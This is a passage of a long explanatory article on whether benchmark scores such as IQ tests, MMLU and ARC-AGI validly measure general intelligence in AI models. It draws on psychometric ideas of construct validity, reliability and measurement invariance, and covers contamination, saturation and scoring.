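# Can benchmark scores measure general intelligence in AI, and does rapid progress excuse their flaws?

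## What it takes to validate a measure of general intelligence

AI developers and researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions with one right answer each. An aggregate score combines results from many tasks or benchmarks into one number, which readers often treat as a measure of a model's general capability or intelligence. Companies rank products by these numbers, forecasters project them into the future, and regulators use them too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. The validity of interpreting a score in this way depends on whether evidence supports that interpretation. Psychologists worked out most of the relevant ideas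 for tests of people, and the IQ test is the clearest example of what goes wrong when a machine takes such a test.

### The same score in a person and in a machine

In 2023 Eka Roivainen, an assessment psychologist at Oulu University Hospital in Finland, gave ChatGPT five written parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most commonly used IQ test. Roivainen reported in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* that the chatbot had a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.9 percent of the 2,450 Americans whose answers set the test's scale. But when asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, it could not give the answer, Sebastian.

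An IQ score is a rank converted into points. The test's makers give it to a large sample of people, set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and place every later test-taker on that distribution. A person's rank on vocabulary questions helps predict how they will do on other tasks, because people who define words well also tend to do well at puzzles and sums, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general factor. Roivainen relied on this pattern, reasoning that the chatbot appeared very intelligent by human standards because verbal and full-scale IQ correlate strongly in the human sample.

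A Google team tested that step a year later. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave ten models a newer edition of the Wechsler test, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 136 on verbal comprehension and 150 on working memory, but only 50 on perceptual reasoning, which consists of visual patterns and puzzles. Only about one in 500 people in the human sample had a gap that wide between verbal and perceptual scores, so this model's high verbal score did not reliably indicate its other abilities. The team could not compute a full-scale IQ because it found no faithful way to give a model the timed tests of processing speed.

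Adapting the tests for machines also changed the tasks. Roivainen had left out Digit Span, in which the examinee repeats a string of digits from memory, arguing that a chatbot has no short-term memory of the relevant kind. The Google team typed the digits into the prompt, and nine of its ten models got top marks. The team acknowledged that some of these adaptations gave models an advantage, since they could consult the full text while answering. On Digit Span, a model may therefore have only copied digits that a person would have had to remember.

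Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also inflate scores. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that training data include many similar tests, and that memorising this material would be enough for a high score. TechRadar's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on the Mensa Norway test but 116 on a custom offline one. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could a difference in difficulty between the two tests.

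Scores have kept rising. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that two models had tied at 145 on a ranking based on Mensa questions. It also described AI IQ, a website that converts results on twelve benchmarks into a single estimated IQ and puts GPT-4 Turbo at about 75. Depending on the measure, one model has an "IQ" of 50, 75, 136 or 150. Defining intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures, as the psychologist Edwin Boring once proposed, does not help. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that, under this definition, an AI system that scores 130 would count as about as intelligent as a person who scores 130, whatever else either can do.

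Human norms also can't separate models that score at the top of the scale. In a follow-up, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) built new versions of the subtests and normed them on models instead of people. The new versions include strings of up to 1,600 items, where the Wechsler test stops at nine. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already gets every memory item right. On algebra problems drawn as pictures, accuracy rose from 31% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so part of the visual weakness seen in 2024 was specific to that generation of models. Norming on models makes it possible to distinguish some of them again, but the resulting score is a rank among models, and its meaning still needs evidence. The team warns against assuming that abilities have the same structure in human brains and in models.

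Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the whole practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The device may return a number, but the arm has no pulse. Their technical version of the objection is a condition called measurement invariance. Suppose that a test-taker's result on item *i* follows

X_i = α_i + λ_i · ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the trait, α_i is the item's baseline, λ_i (the loading) is how strongly the trait moves the result on that item, and ε_i is noise. Psychologists estimate the baselines and loadings from human answers. A test is invariant across two groups if test-takers with the same ξ have the same chances of each result, whichever group they come from. If the baselines or loadings differ for language models, equal scores no longer imply equal amounts of the trait. Digit Span is a likely case: when almost every model gets top marks with the digits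 in view, the item has a high baseline and next to no loading on anything. Sühr and colleagues' own worked example uses a personality test, so it shows how to run the check and leaves open how an IQ test would fare.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

General intelligence is a construct, a quality that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats any capability of a language model, including mathematical reasoning, as a construct. Constructs are common in social science. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from income, education or occupation, and each choice brings its own assumptions.

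Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate it with height. Each ruler reading equals the true height plus a random error, so the average of many readings approaches the true height. People on dating sites overstate their height, men more than women, and averaging their reports does not remove this error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) likewise treats random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity. A model that scores 80% on every rerun of a benchmark has a reliable score, but that score is a poor measure of reasoning if half of the model's right answers come from memorised questions.

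Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Predictive validity is the degree to which the score predicts results outside the test, such as success at real work. The distinction goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They point out that an employer need not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block-test score predicts something the employer does care about.

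Interpreting a test score takes more evidence than using it to make a prediction. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the test is only used to predict sweating. But someone who concludes that the test measures proneness to anxiety also needs evidence against other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. In the example, the investigator then finds that the scores correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims, which rules out ambition.

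Validity therefore belongs to the inferences people draw from a test's scores, not to the test itself. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In 1989, the psychologist Samuel Messick extended the point to actions, defining validity as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores (reproduced in a presentation by NAGB, the board that sets policy for the main national school assessment in the United States). In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), he adds that validity is "a matter of degree" and that new findings can strengthen or overturn it.

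Few tests meet this standard, whether they are for AI or for people. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### What a validator looks for

Evidence about content shows whether a test covers the ability it is meant to measure. A test of reasoning made up only of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, leaves out common sense. Evidence about internal structure shows whether the parts of a test relate to each other as the theory predicts. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues posed algebra problems built on the same equations in both words and pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90% of the word problems and 69% of the picture problems, which would be odd if both sets measured one ability to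 reason about quantities.

A measure should correlate with tests of the same construct (convergent evidence) and correlate less with tests of different constructs (discriminant evidence). Scores on two mathematics benchmarks, such as MATH and FrontierMath, should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a test of verbal fluency. Convergent evidence alone proves little. Sühr and colleagues imagine a new "IntelliBench" whose makers show that models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on theirs. If the older benchmarks really reflect the amount of computing power spent on training, the new one has the same flaw.

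Evidence that a measure is valid includes whether its scores predict results outside the test. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites research in which high scores on medical exam benchmarks did not predict performance on real clinical records. The consequences of using a measure also count as evidence, at least in Messick's tradition. If a developer trains a model towards a benchmark that doesn't measure the skill the developer wants, the score rises but the skill may not improve, a problem teachers know as teaching to the test.

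*Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences to check how often benchmark makers supply such evidence. Its lead author and three other researchers summarised the findings for a general audience in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues). They report that about half of the papers gave no clear definition of what the benchmark was meant to measure, and that the vast majority of the benchmarks departed from best practice in at least one of five areas.

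Salaudeen and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure that starts from the claim. The user of a score first asks whether the claim is about a construct or a criterion, their word for something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook. The user then asks whether the test measured what the claim is about. If not, the user asks whether the score supports the claim directly or only through a construct in between. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured.

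Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a developer claims only that a model answers such questions accurately, GPQA measures this directly. The developer still needs evidence that the questions cover the three sciences and that the result carries over to other question formats. To claim that a higher GPQA score predicts a higher mark in a PhD qualifying exam, the developer needs data linking the two. To claim that the model has general reasoning ability, the developer needs much more. The benchmark must have the right internal structure, and its scores must agree with other measures of reasoning and reflect more than memory. The developer also needs a detailed account of how reasoning should relate to other abilities and to observable results. Cronbach and Meehl called such an account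 a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI lacks one.

Messick (1987), in *Validity*, recognises only one type of validity, construct validity, and treats all evidence as bearing on it. Salaudeen and colleagues disagree on this point. They keep the types separate because a score that reliably predicts something useful can justify a decision even when nobody agrees on the construct behind it. This difference matters in practice for AI because there is little agreement on what "general intelligence" means.

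### Ordering, level and construct claims

People make three kinds of claims from a benchmark score. An ordering claim is that model A beats model B. A level claim is that A has reached a given standard, such as a pass mark or the performance of a human expert. A construct claim is that the score measures a named quality, such as reasoning. Evidence for one kind of claim is not automatically evidence for the others.

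An invented example shows how the first two can differ. Two benchmarks each have 100 questions, drawn from the same four grades of difficulty. The first benchmark has 50 easy, 20 medium, 10 hard and 20 very hard questions, and the second has 50 easy, 10 medium, 30 hard and 10 very hard.

| Model | Questions it can solve | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | easy | 50 | 50 |
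| B | easy and medium | 70 | 60 |
| C | easy, medium and hard | 80 | 90 |

Both benchmarks rank C above B and B above A. With a pass mark of 65, however, B passes the first and fails the second, although B's abilities have not changed. The relative sizes of the gaps also differ. The gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C on the first benchmark, and a third of it on the second.

Scores like these form an ordinal scale, so only their order carries information. On an interval scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. It took evidence to establish that thermometers measure on such a scale. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first trusted mercury thermometers because they roughly agreed with the sense of touch. The readings then turned out to be more regular than touch and to have a nearly linear relation to the pressure of a gas. A measure can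 start from a crude standard and become better than it, but only if researchers find regularities like these.

The distinction matters for aggregate scores, because an average treats points as equal amounts. Suppose A and B also take a further benchmark, on which A scores 80 and B scores 65. B leads 67.5 to 65 when this score is averaged with the first benchmark in the table, but A leads 65 to 62.5 when it is averaged with the second, so the mix of questions determines which model ranks higher. Claims about the pace of progress also depend on how points are spaced. By AI IQ's estimates, the best models gained roughly 60 points in 30 months, but the site converts benchmark results into IQ points through what it calls "hand-calibrated difficulty curves", and different curves would give a different pace.

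Claims about how models rank have the best record. Sühr and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of well-known image-recognition benchmarks, and the models kept their ranking even though their accuracy changed. They add that rankings are this stable only among models trained on the same data, and rival companies train their language models on different data.

### The dispute over rapid progress

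The argument from rapid progress is that AI improves so fast that flaws in measuring it matter little. Its proponents can grant that benchmark scores are rough, that some of the questions have leaked into training data and that nobody has settled what the scores measure. They hold that forecasters and governments most need to know the direction and approximate speed of change. On this view, a modest error in a model's score shifts a forecast by a few months, and newer models soon surpass that score anyway.

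The reply is that practitioners such as doctors, lawyers, programmers and officials must decide whether to rely on a particular model for a particular job. Most of them cannot test it thoroughly themselves, so they use published scores instead. On this view, if nobody has shown that a score predicts performance at their kind of work, they are trusting a tool they cannot assess, and they cannot tell from a steep trend whether it is fit for use today. Bean and colleagues hold that benchmark scores keep improving while real-world applications are much less effective. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that regulation based on unvalidated benchmarks can create "a false sense of security".

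## MMLU and other broad exams read as measures of general ability

Many scores cited as evidence of general ability come from broad exams, which combine results on tasks or questions from many fields into one percentage. GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, established this format in 2018. It combined nine short English tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its creators reasoned that people who know a language can use it for any task, so a model that understood English should do well on all nine.

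Top models beat the human score on GLUE within a year, and on SuperGLUE, its harder 2019 successor, about as quickly. SuperGLUE's creators called it a "general-purpose evaluation of language understanding", a broad claim but still one about language. Microsoft went further when it announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, calling this "an important milestone toward general AI" (quoted in Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*).

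In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) inferred instead from these high scores that the tests must be missing important parts of language understanding. Models had by then trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but no benchmark measured how much they had learned from this text. Their benchmark, MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam.

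The MMLU team claimed that a high score required "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability", and expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". They also wanted to find models' blind spots, and the first results showed many. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, scored 43.9% overall, compared with 25% for random guessing. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry. It could state the order of operations in arithmetic, but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

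Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5%, so GPT-3 was already "above human level" by that standard. The team estimated expert level at about 89.8%, using the 95th-percentile score on each source exam where available and an educated guess elsewhere. In December 2023, according to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, Google's chief executive announced that a version of Gemini had scored 90.0%, making it "the first model to outperform human experts" on MMLU. This claim about the model's level rests on a margin of 0.2 points over a partly guessed standard. The expert standard also combines strong candidates' scores across 57 subjects, which probably no living person would match.

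### The argument that no benchmark can be general

Raji and colleagues argue that GLUE, SuperGLUE and ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition, are wrongly treated as measures of general ability. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in the Sesame Street book that gave their paper its title. Grover visits the museum, which supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms are arbitrary (one holds only carrots) and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

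Their argument begins in the 1980s, when researchers began to compete on shared data with a fixed scoring rule, mostly in speech recognition and machine translation. Validating such a test meant checking whether it matched the job people wanted the computer to do. If the goal is general language understanding, there is no particular job to check the test against.

A test-maker could still choose tasks based on a theory of the ability or a systematic survey of the field, but Raji and colleagues find neither approach behind GLUE or ImageNet. GLUE's creators gathered 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. The resulting tasks neglect negation and pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. ImageNet's creators took their categories from a database of English words that others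 had built for another purpose.

They argue that adding more tasks would not fix this, because understanding a text takes open-ended knowledge of the world as well as knowledge of the language, which is fairly self-contained. Every dataset also reflects where its data came from. One analysis traced 45% of ImageNet's pictures to the United States, and another found that a version built from Hindi searches would contain quite different pictures of weddings and even of spices.

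Averaging the tasks hides what each score means. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat needs 99% or more. Once a field adopts the average as its goal, researchers try to raise it and companies advertise it as proof that a product works.

They would keep benchmarks for specific tasks in a stated context. To study broader abilities, they recommend other methods, including systematically constructed test items, audits, error analysis, and ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

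Nobody has defined the population of tasks that "general ability" covers. This is a stronger objection to benchmarks than their finite size, which is the weakest part of this argument. An opinion poll is finite too, yet a thousand voters can represent millions because the pollster knows the population and can sample from it. MMLU is far broader than GLUE, but its questions are still a sample of what students could find free online.

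### What defenders can reply

Defenders respond to the sampling problem by arguing that if models' abilities rise and fall together, the choice of tasks matters little, because almost any broad selection will rank the models in the same order. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, we can be more confident that a set of benchmarks estimates a general capability when it has both convergent and discriminant evidence.

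There is some evidence that rankings carry over. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, cite studies in which models' order on ImageNet also held on other image-recognition benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines leaderboards for AI agents, where a score depends on both the model and the software around it. On some benchmarks, it found that raw rankings still correlated at 0.85 or more with rankings adjusted for that software and for task difficulty.

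Shared benchmarks also speed up research. Raji and colleagues themselves report that speech and translation researchers went from updating their results about twice a year to checking experiments every hour. They accept that benchmarks are useful but object to calling them general. The defence therefore works best for claims about how models rank, and gives little support to Microsoft's milestone or Google's comparison with experts.

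### How benchmark makers justify their tests

*Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, shows how often the makers of newer tests deal with these objections. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked those by hand, kept 445, and recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

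| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Random sampling of test items, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

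About a fifth of the benchmarks had no definition, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of the existing definitions to be contested. Nearly half of the papers offered no evidence of validity, even though the reviewers counted the mere suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are approximate because reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

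The paper recommends that benchmark makers define what they want to measure, exclude other skills that affect the score, and choose representative items. It also recommends that they acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and argue explicitly for the test's validity. Choosing representative items matters when a benchmark reuses an exam. For example, the questions in AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators, use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with large numbers.

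The paper applies its checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths word problems, and finds it generally valid as a test of grade-school maths. GSM8K's creators also present it as a test of informal reasoning, but the problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well. Supporting this wider claim requires evidence of how much each skill contributes to the scores.

### What survives a retest

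A direct way to test a benchmark is to rebuild it, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions, to produce a test set of 10,000 images. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test. The best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the team estimated that the losses amounted to about five years of progress.

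The order of the models barely moved. The models ranked 1st, 21st, 30th and 64th on the old test came 3rd, 21st, 30th and 64th on the new one. A straight line describes the relation well, with both accuracies in percent:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues considered three causes for the drop. The first was chance, but a sample of 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point, too small to explain the drop. The second was overfitting, since researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for years. Overfitting should have hurt the latest models most, because they came after the most tuning. Instead, each point gained on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one, so models with higher scores lost less. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When it kept only the easiest images from its pool, the models almost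 recovered their old scores.

ImageNet scores are reliable for ranking models but not for measuring their absolute accuracy. Whether a model reaches "human-level" accuracy can depend on how strictly someone filtered the photographs.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied how differences in training data affect comparisons between language models. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about the kind of test during training, such as adding question-and-answer exercises to the training text. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test's own questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a systematic way to train on the test task, which scores documents by their similarity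 to benchmark examples and keeps the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K, and split them into those trained before and after November 2023. They modelled accuracy A as

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power spent on pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

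The team then gave every model the same practice before testing it. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. When the team gave practice only to a copy of each older model, the copies scored about 9 and 22 points higher than the originals, roughly the gap between the generations.

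Memorised questions are unlikely to explain newer models' lead on MMLU. The standard method for scoring two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, takes whichever answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no lead under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, a lead appeared, because newer models had become better at the format.

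MMLU's first results already contained a hint of this. UnifiedQA, a model trained on other question-and-answer datasets, scored 48.9% and beat GPT-3, which was about sixteen times its size.

A higher MMLU score may therefore reflect more knowledge or more practice, and the score alone does not show which. Larger training runs still went with higher scores once the models had equal practice, and computing power predicted scores even more closely than before. The largest of the 56 models had 70 billion parameters, so the results do not show how much practice adds to the scores of today's leading models.

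Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to rankings, with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 for models as released to 0.76 after each model had trained on the same material for each benchmark. Ignoring ties, this means that the share of pairs put in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. Even the two maths benchmarks had ranked the released models quite differently, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84 after the training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar gains with a method that needs no training set.

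This is good evidence for the defenders' view that different exams measure something in common, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single underlying factor dominates the adjusted scores. But the adjusted ranking measures what they call model potential, or performance after further training. That helps a company that plans to adapt a model to its own task. A doctor or lawyer who uses a chatbot unmodified needs to know how it performs now, and the original rankings, which measure that, still disagree. The experiment also covered only models of up to 14 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot easily repeat it on commercial models whose weights are private.

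### Faulty questions, contamination and saturation

Some benchmark questions are flawed. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) reports that the computer scientists Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong estimate that up to one in twenty of the items they examined are invalid. Their method looks for questions that unusually many models get wrong, then uses a language model to help choose which ones people should review. Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged had real flaws. One answer key accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars". In one case, corrections moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

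Errors like these matter most near the top of the scale. If 5% of an answer key is wrong, a model that knows every right answer scores about 95%, and a model that scores higher has matched some of the key's mistakes. OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified partly because its tests rejected correct solutions.

Contamination is hard to rule out for MMLU, since its questions came from the open web, where developers also collect training text. *Measuring what Matters* argues that a popular benchmark can become a worse measure even if no question leaks, because researchers keep the techniques that raise its score. It also cites a retest of GSM8K in which models did significantly worse on new, similar questions, and names contamination as the likely cause. The ImageNet retest suggests that slightly harder questions could also explain such a drop.

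The most common fate of a successful benchmark is saturation, the point at which it no longer separates the leading models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it on 60 text benchmarks with the index

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The best model's score is s₁, the fifth-best model's is s₅, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. The saturation index, S, is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to SE. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

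That count depends heavily on how the team calculates noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, it treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test as long as MMLU's, with 14,079 questions. The index is then about 0.75, which counts as highly saturated. With the full number of questions, it would be almost zero. When the team checked the effect of using the full number, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of its five saturation bands, although their order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

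Akhtar and colleagues also found documented quality problems, such as contamination or wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four benchmarks in the sample were private, which is too few to rule out an effect.

If a benchmark is valid, scores near its ceiling may show that models have mastered its task. MMLU's task is answering multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, so even a perfect score would not support the further claim that a model has general ability.

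In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* declared the usual kind of reasoning benchmark obsolete, meaning text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can finish in a few hours. It proposes dropping at least one of these limits, for example by using pictures, longer projects, or mathematical problems that no human has solved. It says reasoning tests can still help show whether an AI system failed at a long practical job because it could not reason through the problems along the way.

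## ARC-AGI and the AGI score: tests built from a definition of intelligence

Raji and colleagues object to reading GLUE and ImageNet scores as general ability, partly because the benchmarks' makers did not choose their tasks from a theory of the ability they wanted to test. Two other projects derived their tests from definitions of intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and in 2019 published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles to measure it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who had led the MMLU team, and 32 co-authors defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparison with a well-educated adult. They scored models on ten abilities taken from a theory of human cognition.

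### Why skill is not intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but its programmers had supplied the method, which was useless beyond similar board games.

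Developers can "buy" skill for a system, as Chollet puts it, by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying huge amounts of training data. Even a program that only looks up the most similar situation in its memory could master any video game if it had enough recorded play. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

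Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes the expected value of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start, and experience is the information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is high when the final test differs greatly from anything the system or its developers could prepare for. The system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks, weighted by how much the person measuring it values each one. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 hours and the other after 100, the first is more intelligent.

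The formula can't be applied directly because it expresses these quantities through the lengths of the shortest programs that do certain jobs, and no general method exists for finding those programs. Chollet also accepts that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. Instead of calculating the formula, he designed ARC's puzzles to keep priors and experience small and roughly equal for everyone.

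### How an ARC puzzle works

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has up to three attempts to draw the second, which must be the right size and have every square correct.

One of Chollet's puzzles requires completing a symmetrical pattern. A simplified version uses single rows of five squares. In the first example, "yellow, grey, blue, blank, yellow" becomes "yellow, grey, blue, grey, yellow". The rule could be to make the row a mirror image of itself, or to fill the blank with the second colour. In the second example, "green, pink, red, pink, blank" becomes "green, pink, red, pink, green". Filling in the second colour would have given pink, so only the mirror rule fits both examples. The test row is "red, blue, green, blank, blank", and the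 missing colours are blue and then red.

Solving ARC-AGI puzzles takes no language, school knowledge or learned symbols. Chollet limited the required knowledge to what developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as a sense of small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that agents pursue goals. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old solutions should not help. The original set had 400 puzzles for training and 600 for evaluation. Chollet kept 200 of the evaluation puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

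The ARC-AGI score is the share of puzzles solved, so it measures skill at tasks that are supposed to be new. It can be read as a measure of intelligence only if test-takers start with little relevant knowledge. Chollet wrote that people should not use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Today's language models were trained on much of the internet, and some were also trained on puzzles of the same kind, so it is not clear that the test suits them.

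### Three versions in seven years

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 87.5% on the first version of the benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had tested o3 with OpenAI and joined the announcement. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, puts o3's cost at $4,500 a puzzle, compared with $12 for OpenAI's later GPT-5.2. If intelligence is defined as efficiency, that difference ought to matter, but a score that counts only correct answers doesn't reflect it.

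ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. ARC Prize (2025) reported that, at launch, plain language models scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24%. According to the survey, the winners relied on synthetic data (computer-generated practice puzzles). Chollet had wanted to avoid tasks that allow this, because such data can raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent. The organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), also describes a form of overfitting that depends on what models already know.

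ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still puzzles with small video games in March 2026. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid and comes with no instructions, so the player must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. People could solve all the games, but ARC Prize (2026) reported that the leading AI systems scored 0.26%.

The scoring rule is closer to Chollet's definition than before, because it counts how much experience a player needs. For each level, the organisers took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. *Schema* (2026) explains that a model that takes more actions than this gets credit equal to the square of the ratio of the human number to its own, and that later levels count for more. A model that takes 40 actions where the human number is 20 gets a quarter of the credit for that level. The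 rule still doesn't account for what the model learned before the game began. It also leaves out computing time and money, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, calls the choice to reduce all forms of efficiency to action counts an "opinionated decision".

Models caught up within six months. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 99.9% in its best run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures came from roughly 500 members of the public and leave out anyone who failed to finish a level, so the standard is somewhat higher than typical human performance.

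The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize had paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted. GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than people in actions but much less efficient in money, and Chollet's definition alone doesn't settle which matters more. He mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency it could include.

### The same model with different software

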